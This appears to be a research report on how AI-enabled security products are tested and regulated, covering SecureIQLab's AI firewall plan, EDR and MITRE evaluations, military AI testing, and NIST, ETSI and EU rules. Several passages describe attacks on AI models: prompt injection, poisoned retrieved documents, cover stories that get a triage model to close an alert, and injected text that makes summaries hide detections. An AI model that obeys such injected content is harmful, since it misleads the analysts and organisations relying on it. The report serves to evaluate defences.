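The laboratory wrote the statement itself, and the statement contains at least one mistake. It gives the identification number of SecureIQLab's earlier cloud-firewall test, but the public register entry, AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), lists a different number. This looks like a copying error and does not affect the quality of the test. In June 2026, the entry did not yet show a verdict on compliance.

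### A test designed for AI firewalls

SecureIQLab's plan has 32 scenarios, of which 24 are attacks or other harmful events and eight are legitimate uses that resemble attacks.

| Part of the test | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text going into the model | 8 | A prompt injection hidden in outside content |
| Text coming out of the model | 13 | A reply that reveals another user's data |
| Documents the model retrieves | 3 | False information meant to change a business decision |
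| Legitimate use | 8 | Security training material that discusses prompt injection |

The false-information scenario is particularly valuable because it resembles a cover story. The legitimate uses are also realistic, and include an order number that looks like a password, a harassment policy that contains sensitive words and a long contract to be summarised. However, the plan does not give the number of requests in each scenario. If there were only one, a product that passed all eight could still have a false-positive rate of up to 31%, by the formula for runs without an error. Repeating the same eight requests would hardly lower that limit.

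For each attack, a product earns 100% if it blocks and logs the attack, 75% if it blocks without logging, 25% if it only logs, and nothing if it does neither. Two products can therefore get the same score even if one blocks more attacks. A product that blocks and logs 70 of 100 attacks and misses the rest would score 70%. A product that blocks and logs 60 and only logs the other 40 would also score 70%, although it would let ten more attacks through.

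How the test scores false positives could matter even more. If all 32 scenarios counted equally towards one score, a useless product that blocked and logged everything would score 75%. SecureIQLab says it weights results by risk and relevance to businesses, but the plan doesn't give the weights or the penalty for blocking legitimate work.

SecureIQLab's plan also omits the check with the product turned off. If an attack fails because the underlying model refuses it, none of the four scores clearly applies. SecureIQLab promises to repeat every test case but does not state how many times. It also does not say how many attempts its human testers get or whether they adapt their attacks to each product. AutoDojo showed how much such adaptation can matter. The plan does not cover standalone firewalls for AI agents.

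As of early December 2026, SecureIQLab does not appear to have published any results. Its plan allows for delays while vendors become available, fix problems or handle newly discovered vulnerabilities, so the lack of results is not evidence that the products did badly. Until it publishes scores that buyers can use to choose a product, they can use its scenarios as a checklist for a trial. In March, another laboratory, NSS Labs, announced its own programme for testing AI protection systems.

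### Cloud firewalls with two sets of scores

SecureIQLab (2026) tested 12 cloud firewalls, which filter traffic to and from the servers a company rents from a cloud provider. It installed them on identical Amazon servers and ran more than 4,500 attacks between July and October 2025. The firewalls averaged 66.7% for security, 84.4% for ease of operation and 94.3% for compliance with rules and policies, but only 48.7% against 52 techniques for evading detection.

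Palo Alto Networks (2026), whose product came first, advertised the same test with different figures.

| | SecureIQLab's announcement | Palo Alto Networks' advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Products compared | 12 | 11 |
| Highest security score | 98.5% | 99.07% |
| Average security score | 66.7% | 64.55% |

A news summary, BriefGlance's *Cloud Firewalls Have a 54-Point Security Gap, Landmark Study Finds* (2026), gives the same highest score as Palo Alto Networks but still counts 12 products. It gives a lowest score of 44.81%, compared with 36.3% in SecureIQLab's announcement. Leaving out the worst product would not explain the difference, because that would have raised SecureIQLab's average to about 69.5%, which is higher than the advertised average. The laboratory may have recalculated the scores, but none of the three accounts explains the change. Both versions show a gap of more than 50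 points between the best and worst products, so the main finding does not depend on which is right.

The advertisement also claims a lead of nearly 20 points over "the next closest 'Leader' competitor", which scored 79.52%. "Leader" is one segment of SecureIQLab's ranking, which combines security with ease of operation. A firewall outside that segment could have come closer on security alone, so a buyer would need the full comparison to know the lead over all the firewalls tested.

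### Does a product's score measure its AI?

SecureIQLab tested the Palo Alto Networks firewall as a whole, and its published findings do not separate the contribution of AI from that of fixed rules, lists of known threats or other components. Palo Alto Networks nevertheless says in *SECUREIQLAB REPORT* that the test "directly validates" Precision AI, its brand of AI technology. Measuring the AI's contribution would require running the same attacks with the AI component switched off, if the product allows it.

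The same limitation applies to AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), which covers endpoint detection and response (EDR) products and related products and services. EDR products record activity on an organisation's computers and flag suspicious behaviour. AV-Comparatives, another testing laboratory, imitated a 14-stage attack, from the first break-in to control of the network. It ran every product in detection-only mode, because blocking an early stage would have prevented testers from seeing how well the product detected later ones.

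For each stage, the testers distinguished between an alert, which an analyst sees at once, and telemetry, which an analyst has to search for. They also carried out harmless administrative work to see whether it triggered alerts. Nine products earned certification by making most stages visible, giving analysts enough context and keeping alerts manageable. The announcement doesn't include overall scores, so readers cannot compare their spread with that of the firewall scores.

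It also leaves out the number of products tested, because AV-Comparatives names only those that passed. Nine passes out of ten would suggest an easier test or a stronger field than nine out of 30. A buyer also cannot tell whether a product missing from the list failed or never entered. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) discloses the total, reporting that 11 of 14 products passed a test of attack prevention.

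AV-Comparatives notes that vendors increasingly use AI to summarise detections for analysts. Summaries were the easiest task to manipulate in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, but AV-Comparatives describes no attempt to mislead the AI with injected text. A certified product could therefore detect an attack but omit it from the summary an analyst reads.

Whole-product tests are still the right kind for most buying decisions, because customers need protection regardless of which component provides it. But they are poor evidence for a vendor's claim that AI is what makes its product better.

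### Why vendors left MITRE's test

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use. MITRE began its ATT&CK Evaluations in 2019 because other laboratories' methods differed too much to give consistent results. In the yearly Enterprise test, its staff imitate real groups of attackers and record what each product detects.

Participation is voluntary and has fallen sharply. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) gives these figures:

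| Year | Participants | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | Average of 75% |
| 2023 | 29 | Average of 73% |
| 2024 | 19 | Two thirds of participants below 50% |
| 2025 | 11 | Average of almost 100% |

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports 30 participants in 2023. MITRE imitates different attackers each year, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

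Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew from MITRE's 2025 test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), each said it wanted to concentrate on developing its products. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that the test takes up a lot of vendors' time. He also acknowledged that MITRE had let its annual planning forum with vendors lapse, and that it may have made the test too difficult.

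Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which took part in 2025, said the MITRE test had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity instead of better security. Vishal Santharam of ManageEngine, which was developing a competing product, pointed out that MITRE had begun counting alerts in 2024, so the results would show if a vendor flagged everything.

Techzine reports that in 2024 some vendors chose settings that turned all kinds of background noise into alerts, which would have overwhelmed a real security team. The scoring was also flawed because one missed alert could cause a second failure at a later step.

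The official explanation is plausible but incomplete. Palo Alto Networks earned one of AV-Comparatives' nine certificates in 2026 and has joined another testing programme, described below. Evidently it was still willing to spend time on independent tests but preferred others to MITRE's, at least for now.

The near-perfect average in 2025 may largely reflect which products remained in the test. Suppose six of the 19 products in 2024 had scored 95% and the other 13 had scored 40%, for an average of 57%. If only those six had returned in 2025, the average would have risen to 95% without any product improving.

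A vendor's absence from one year's test is weak evidence about its product, because vendors that reported strong results have also left. Before leaving, SentinelOne reported detecting 108 of 109 attack steps in 2022, and Palo Alto Networks claimed a perfect score in 2023. CrowdStrike skipped the 2024 test and reported 100% detection in 2025.

### What MITRE changed

For its 2025 test, MITRE (2025) imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. The test included attacks on cloud systems for the first time and put more emphasis on blocking attacks. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes seven protection tests, one of which contained only harmless activity. Products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of that activity.

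MITRE dropped one of the seven because it was too hard to tell an attacker's changes to login systems from an administrator's. That was reasonable, since a test without clear answers cannot be scored fairly, but customers' products still have to make that distinction. Forrester also notes that some vendors entered a collection of security products, whereas in earlier years most entered only their EDR tool. A buyer of one component cannot assume that it would achieve the same results alone.

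MITRE does not rank participants. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Trifiletti presents the test as a way for vendors and defenders to learn together and attributes changes in participation to vendors' shifting priorities. Clancy's admissions are more informative than Trifiletti's account. MITRE promised to revive the vendor forum for 2026, and Poireault reports that MITRE set up an advisory council in February to support the ATT&CK programme.

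Some evidence suggests there is a 2026 round. Field Effect (2026), which sells managed detection services, announced in May that it would take part in that year's MITRE evaluations. It did not say which one, and MITRE runs others besides the Enterprise test. No list of participants or results for 2026 seems to have appeared by early December, though MITRE did not release the 2025 results until 10 December 2025.

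Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had also joined PIVOT, a programme from the London laboratory SE Labs, by its launch in September 2026. Testers imitate known attack groups and follow each attack to the end, which shows whether a product stops it early or detects it but lets it spread. SE Labs plans to show its evidence to the research firms Gartner and Forrester before publishing results in January 2027. It has already named these vendors, so readers will notice if one is missing from the results.

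### What can a buyer infer from selective results?

SecureIQLab's rules for AI firewall tests let a vendor ask to withdraw only if its product is outside the test's scope or not yet generally available, or if SecureIQLab decides that publishing the results would not serve the public interest. The public-interest exception is vague, and vendors can apply until the end of the dispute stage, by which point they have seen their preliminary results. But a vendor that withdraws after testing still appears in the report as "Tested, not published". A buyer who sees this label has a good reason to ask the vendor for its results, although the label does not prove that the product did badly.

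When some products' scores are missing, a buyer can only calculate a range for the whole group's average. Suppose SecureIQLab published results for 12 of the 18 products it considered, with an average of 80%. The average for all 18 would be between 53%, if the other six had all scored zero, and 87%, if they had all scored 100%. It would be close to the published 80% only if the missing products scored about the same, on average, as the others.

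Another problem is that vendors may know part of a test in advance. Techzine calls MITRE's test "open-book" because vendors know which threat to expect and can adjust their products during the test. MITRE's Lex Crumpton says vendors receive a document describing the scope but do not know which techniques MITRE will choose from it. Vendors can therefore prepare for a particular group of attackers without knowing every step.

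SecureIQLab dated its AI firewall test plan 4 March, almost 11 weeks before testing was due to start. A vendor could use that time to fix a general weakness, which would benefit customers, or to train its filter on examples that closely match the 32 scenarios. Using default settings does not prevent such training, because the vendor chooses the defaults. The plan gives only the aim of each scenario, which makes it harder to prepare for the exact wording used in the test. A held-out test set or an adaptive attacker would better distinguish general improvement from preparation for these scenarios.

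A product tested in many categories will also tend to have something good to advertise. If it had an independent 20% chance of a perfect result in each of ten categories, it would have an 89% chance of at least one. Vendors can also choose how to count. In 2023, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score in MITRE's test, but Microsoft and CrowdStrike also claimed 100% by using a broader definition of detection. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) quotes Forrester analyst Allie Mellen warning that vendors who claim 100% may be showing only favourable results or using unrealistic settings.

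The best protection against selective vendor claims is to read the full results from the same run, including false positives and alert counts. Sophos advertised its 2025 MITRE result as its best ever, with "zero misses". According to Forrester, Sophos also generated hundreds of alerts, some of which its console may hide from analysts, and blocked harmless activity in the false-positive test.

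## How do armed forces test their AI systems?

Armed forces first check an AI system against its specifications, then test it with the people and equipment it would work with in combat. The United States has detailed rules for this and a test office whose independence is established by law. But the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, cut at least two thirds of the office's civilian posts in 2025 and removed the office's public reports from its website in 2026. The rules also don't cover generative AI, including language models.

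### From stored data to the battlefield

Developmental testing shows engineers, while they are still building a system, whether its parts work and what they need to fix. In operational testing, military users operate the system under conditions that resemble combat. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, calls operational testing especially important because a weapon can meet every technical specification and still be of little use to the people who operate it.

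An AI system can perform much worse in the field than its model does on stored images. Suppose a model recognises 95% of drones in a set of stored images. In the field, the camera gets a usable picture of 80% of approaching drones, the model recognises 95% of those, and the operator responds in time to 90% of its warnings. The system as a whole deals with 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 68%, of the drones. If the enemy starts flying low behind trees, so that the camera sees only half of them, the figure falls to 43%, even though the model's score on stored images is still 95%.

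The operator's 90% can also change because people who get many false warnings learn to ignore them, as Axelsson predicted for intrusion detectors. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly cautions that technical measures of a model may not match how well the system performs in operations.

### The American manual

The main US rules for operational testing of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and concentrates on models trained on labelled examples. It distinguishes four sets of data:

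- Developers use training data to build the model.
- They use validation data to tune it.
- Developers and testers share a test set, so that both measure the model in the same way.
- Testers keep an independent test set from the developers. It must contain none of the earlier examples and should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs.

The independent set is the kind of held-out set that commercial laboratories struggle to maintain, and the manual calls for testers to enlarge it over time. Military testers should also get much more access than a commercial laboratory usually has, including to the training data and the model's parameters.

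Testers then have to evaluate the model inside the complete system, because its behaviour can change if, for example, engineers have compressed it to fit a vehicle's computer. They must also examine whether operators can predict what the system will do and notice when it goes wrong. After the system enters service, testers have to support monitoring that detects drift and allows a return to an earlier version.

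The manual also requires attacks on the AI as part of live fire testing, which measures how well a system survives and how much damage it can do. These include data poisoning (tampering with the data used to build or test a model), evasion and extraction. In AI security, extraction usually means stealing a model or its training data, but the manual's glossary defines it as using AI to retrieve information from data, which is not an attack. The manual also doesn't specify a minimum number of attempts or what the attacker knows, so two test teams could follow it and test a system against very different attackers.

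The most detailed rules for operational testing exclude generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. That was defensible in 2024, but it means the rules do not cover a language model that summarises intelligence or triages alerts on a military network. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives separate guidance for the earlier stage, developmental testing.

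Testing against a realistic opponent is also expensive. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reports in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies to test against. Rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated simulations of them. The office also wants more cyber red teams and more people who understand how AI can be used to attack and defend networks. Four months before the staff cuts, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) had already described a lack of facilities, tools and expertise for testing against AI and other new technologies.

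### What makes the test office independent?

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the officials who buy the weapons.

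The armed services run most tests themselves. For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E decides whether the test plans are good enough and writes its own evaluation of the results. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E approved 87 test plans in the year to September 2025, often with conditions. It rejected one plan and one broader test strategy because there was too little money to validate the simulations they relied on.

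The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Some of the systems tested differed from the ones that troops would receive, and some tests excluded cyberattacks on networks. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness DOT&E could assess, it found four (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With so few systems, this is weak evidence of a real decline. Even if the true rate were still 53%, there would be about a one in five chance of finding four or fewer effective. These totals cover weapon systems of every kind, with no separate figure for AI.

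### The cuts of 2025

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to shrink. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work. Hegseth estimated savings of $300 million a year. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025).

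The best evidence on what happened next is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The audit gives the number of authorised civilian posts by area.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
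| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports another count from the same audit, in which the office had 126 posts before the cuts, 106 of them filled. The reduction was therefore two thirds or three quarters, depending on the count. By January, the cyber programme, which is the most relevant to the kinds of tool covered in earlier sections, had recovered almost all its posts, while land warfare had recovered one of the 15 it lost.

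The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, which eased some of the workload. Some programmes had ended or merged, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The original 89 posts had about three programmes each. With the shorter list, 30 posts would have had nearly six each, and the 45 posts of January 2026 about four.

Staff told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. The audit is strong evidence that the office can do less, but it does not identify a faulty weapon that was missed because of the cuts. DOT&E's own figures are not yet conclusive, because about eight months of the year they cover came before the memo.

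The bigger gap in oversight may be in fast-track programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier", a route for fielding new equipment quickly. DOT&E's staff worry that the armed services could choose this route to avoid testing. Software and AI change quickly, so developers have good reasons to want a fast route, but systems that take it can easily miss independent testing.

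### 800 findings about medical chatbots

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also tested language models in a crowdsourced exercise with the non-profit Humane Intelligence, described in DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025). More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system. They used fictional patients to test how three popular language models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice. The organisers hid the models' identities to prevent bias.

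The participants produced more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases, about four per person, and some related to patients' demographics. The department has not published how many of the findings were duplicates, how serious they were or how many conversations it took to produce them. Without the number of conversations, nobody can calculate a failure rate or compare the exercise with a later one. The department also withheld the three models' names and most of the details.

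The department called this exercise red teaming, but its description fits realistic user testing better. Participants were told to imitate ordinary medical situations, and the published account does not mention anyone playing an enemy who wants the chatbot to fail. The exercise was worthwhile because clinicians are the right people to notice a dangerous summary, but it is weak evidence of how the chatbot would respond to a deliberate attack. The office planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future products, and to write a guide so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises.

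### DARPA's work on deception and attack

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019. Most defences at the time protected an AI model against one known attack. The programme aimed to develop defences that would work against broad classes of attack, and fair ways of testing them.

The programme, now finished, mainly produced public tools rather than finished protection for weapons. One tool, Armory, lets researchers run different attacks and defences under the same conditions. The programme also produced the APRICOT dataset, which contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns designed to make image-recognition models detect objects that are not there. Researchers placed the patterns in real scenes, so the photographs include the changes in distance, angle and light under which a physical attack has to work.

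DARPA's current programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build an exemplary red team, equipped and trained to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic exercises. The attacks of interest include data poisoning, physical patterns like those in APRICOT, and model theft. If the programme works, it would supply the capable opponent that the testing manual calls for but does not define. Its findings about particular systems would be valuable to an enemy, so the most useful ones will probably stay secret.

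### Who approves a British system?

The UK Ministry of Defence puts more weight on named people who answer for the risk. Its November 2024 directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, applies the ministry's ethical principles throughout an AI system's life. Project teams must assess the ethical risks, plan how to test and assure the system, and keep reviewing it once it is in use.

Each major part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee this work. The level of approval depends on the risk, and the most serious cases go to the ministry's leadership and ministers. This makes it hard for a project team to accept a grave risk on its own. But a minister who approves a system depends on evidence from officials lower down, and may want the system for other reasons. The directive does not create a British equivalent of DOT&E to check that evidence and report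 on it to the legislature.

### Inside knowledge or outside scrutiny?

Armed forces have strong reasons to test their AI systems themselves. Internal testers can see classified intelligence about an enemy's methods, inspect the model, work with the soldiers who will use it and keep their test data secret. An outside laboratory would need security clearances and a firing range before it could begin. Civilian law offers few alternatives to internal testing. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military purposes.

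The organisation being checked controls the checkers' resources, which is a weakness. DOT&E kept its legal duties in 2025, but the secretary used a single memo to remove most of the people who carried them out. Congress has since required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, argue in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that the department is not meeting this requirement.

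Secrecy can also protect the department from criticism. In summer 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered 25 years of unclassified reports removed from the public website, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. The official reason, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), is that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

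That concern is reasonable, because harmless facts can be revealing when combined. But the old reports had been public for years, and any serious adversary could already have copied them. POGO found that the files were still on the department's website on 17 August, with only the links removed, and it published its own copies. The policy will probably do more to keep future reports from taxpayers than past ones from foreign intelligence services. The department could withhold the details of each weakness and still publish how many systems it tested, how many passed and how many tests were inadequate.

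GAO's audits are a workable compromise. The auditors work for Congress, can interview Pentagon staff and publish their findings. They examine the testing system rather than repeating the tests, so they can show that an office lacks people or data but not that a particular model fails against a particular attack. They also cannot make the Pentagon act. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for modernising weapons testing, such as involving testers earlier and testing in repeated cycles. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven and partly with five. Eight months later, according to Warren and Norcross, it had not addressed any of the recommendations.

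## What do standards and laws require of the tools?

None of the main standards and laws in the United States and Europe requires the maker of an AI-enabled security tool to show how many attacks it catches or how easily someone can fool it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require outside assessment of some security products from December 2027, but the assessment will mainly cover weaknesses in the product itself, such as a flaw that lets an intruder take it over. The strictest rules in the EU's AI Act do not cover most security tools. American guidance on AI-enabled defence is voluntary and unfinished.

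Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Within a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a vendor following the standard has to run a test only if the standard says it "shall".

### NIST's drafts

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary list of outcomes that organisations use to plan their security. One of the profile's three parts, "Defend", is about using AI for defence, including sorting alerts and coordinating agents that respond to attacks. Some of its advice fits the experimental evidence well:

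- Check that a defensive AI capability is mature enough for its purpose before deploying it, and keep checking.
- Track precision, recall and drift against the organisation's own security goals.
- Analyse how often people override the model.
- Decide in advance when to switch off the model's autonomy, and be ready to restore a validated earlier version.

The draft also warns that accuracy is often a poor measure of how adequate a model is, and that a combined measure such as an F1 score can hide the errors that matter most. It advises organisations to log changes to a model, its training data and its settings.

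The advice is much less specific about testing. Megas and colleagues illustrate when a defensive tool is mature enough only by linking to a Google Cloud blog post that introduces a Google product. They expect organisations to learn from AI red teaming, but the "Defend" part gives this outcome the third of three priority levels and adds only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. It doesn't call for an outside tester or a minimum number of attempts.

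The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller draft that year. In mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies must use instead of "Artificial Intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September.

In a second project, NIST will adapt SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls used by US federal agencies, to AI systems. It will produce "overlays", each a set of controls selected and adjusted for one type of use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, for language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. A malware classifier would fall under the overlay for predictive models, and a response agent under the one for single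 agents. However, the overlays are meant to protect information and users, not to measure how well a tool detects attacks.

By October 2026, the project had released a concept paper and an outline of the predictive overlay, which is a discussion draft (NIST, 2026). The existing catalogue includes independent penetration tests, but its standard baseline requires them only for systems where a breach would do the most harm.

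### Standards that vendors can use now

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a finished European standard. It covers AI systems that organisations deploy, so a triage model falls within it. It distinguishes developers, who create or adapt a system, from operators, who run it.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers test before release, and operators test before deployment | Both use independent security testers with relevant skills |
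| Models from other companies | Developers and operators re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Developers help operators evaluate changes, for example through early access |
| Updates | Operators tell users before updating a model | Developers test a major update as if it were a new model |
| Monitoring | Operators log what the system and its users do | Operators analyse the logs for drift, attacks and unexpected behaviour |

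The standard also requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but it doesn't define how strong those attacks should be. A vendor could therefore meet the testing requirement with its own staff and a fixed list of prompts. The vendor could also skip the retest after a major update, although Shire and Kim's experiment showed how much an update can raise false positives.

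National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, but companies do not have to follow it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated EU directive or regulation. A separate ETSI specification for judging conformance was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

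ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI. It covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records. An outside certifier, following the rules in ISO/IEC 42006, can audit a security vendor against the standard and issue a certificate.

That certificate covers the vendor's management system, not its product. The vendor must show that it has and follows a process for verifying its AI systems, but the standard does not prescribe adversarial tests. If the vendor plans to run the same 100 prompts before every release, the auditor can confirm that it ran them without finding out whether a product that passes would resist a real attacker. A buyer can still learn from the audit whether, for example, the vendor records model changes and investigates failures.

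### The AI Act's robustness rule

Article 15 of the EU AI Act would demand a lot of security tools if it applied to them. It requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

The article also requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidential information and flaws in the model. A cover story that gets a triage model to close an alert is an input designed to cause a mistake.

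But most security tools are not high-risk under the Act. An AI system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, or if it is part of certain products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure. Under Recital 55, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components, which excludes an intrusion detector at a power company. Its examples of safety components include water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

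Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding on their own, and the meaning of "solely" could be disputed. For example, a product that detects intruders and also shuts down dangerous machinery has more than a cybersecurity purpose. A security tool could also be high-risk because Annex III covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A product sold to rate employees as insider threats might qualify.

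The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates them. A triage product sold to both an army and a hospital would still be subject to the Act when the hospital used it.

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. An amending law that delayed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to ensure that companies had the necessary standards before the rules applied.

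### The European cybersecurity standard in preparation

Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an approved standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise. The European Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. EN 18286, a standard on quality management, reached this stage on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how a company manages its work.

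The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC issued *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) as a draft in May. Germany's public enquiry ran until 15 July, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

The draft is meant to support Article 15 and is aimed at high-risk systems, though other providers can use it. Its testing chapter covers adversarial and red-team tests, assumptions about what the attacker knows, the points in a system's life that trigger testing, and acceptance criteria. These sections are much closer to what a serious test needs than ETSI's general instruction to test for security. However, if a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation.

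The draft's definitions could affect which attacks get tested. It defines prompt injection as text containing instructions, which would leave out the cover stories that fooled models in the experiments by Canale and by Choi and colleagues. Its definition of model evasion is broader, covering any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider that tested only for prompt injection would miss cover stories, the more effective attack, so the final standard would benefit from naming them.

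Correcting such gaps could take time. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive and CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they will address the comments after publication, in the standard's next version.

### Must an AI firewall have an independent test?

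The AI Act contains no general requirement for independent evaluation of AI firewalls, although a vendor may tell buyers otherwise. A filter that protects a bank's customer-service chatbot is not on the Act's high-risk list, and the chatbot is usually not on it either.

The claim is slightly stronger if the firewall protects a high-risk system, such as a model that screens job applicants. The model's provider has to show that the model resists attack and may rely on the firewall to do so. The Act also requires a written agreement under which component suppliers give the provider the information and technical access it needs. The firewall's vendor might therefore have to share test results, but it would not have to hire a laboratory.

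Even the hiring model would not need an outside assessor, because the Act lets providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. The Act requires outside assessment for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it under other EU laws. In those cases, the assessor examines the whole system and does not certify the firewall separately.

The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. This duty has applied since August 2025 and falls on the model's maker. A firewall or triage product may run on such a model, but testing the model alone cannot show whether the product's filters, instructions and permissions work. Sellers can accurately tell customers that an independent test can help them demonstrate compliance.

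### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, with or without AI. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and give a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027 under the regulation as adopted.

The required assessment depends on a product's core function:

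| Type of product | Class | When an outside body must assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Most software | Default | Never |
| Antivirus software, and systems that collect and compare security logs | Important, class I | If the maker has not fully applied suitable approved standards, specifications or certification |
| Firewalls, intrusion detection and intrusion prevention | Important, class II | Always, though an approved EU certificate can take the place of the usual assessment |

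A triage model built into an event-management system would normally fall into class I with the rest of the system. A separate tool that only summarises alerts might stay in the default class. An AI firewall is harder to classify, because it filters text going to a model, while a traditional firewall controls network traffic. Products developed exclusively for defence or national security are exempt. A service that runs entirely in the vendor's cloud may also fall outside the regulation, although other EU security rules can apply to its operator.

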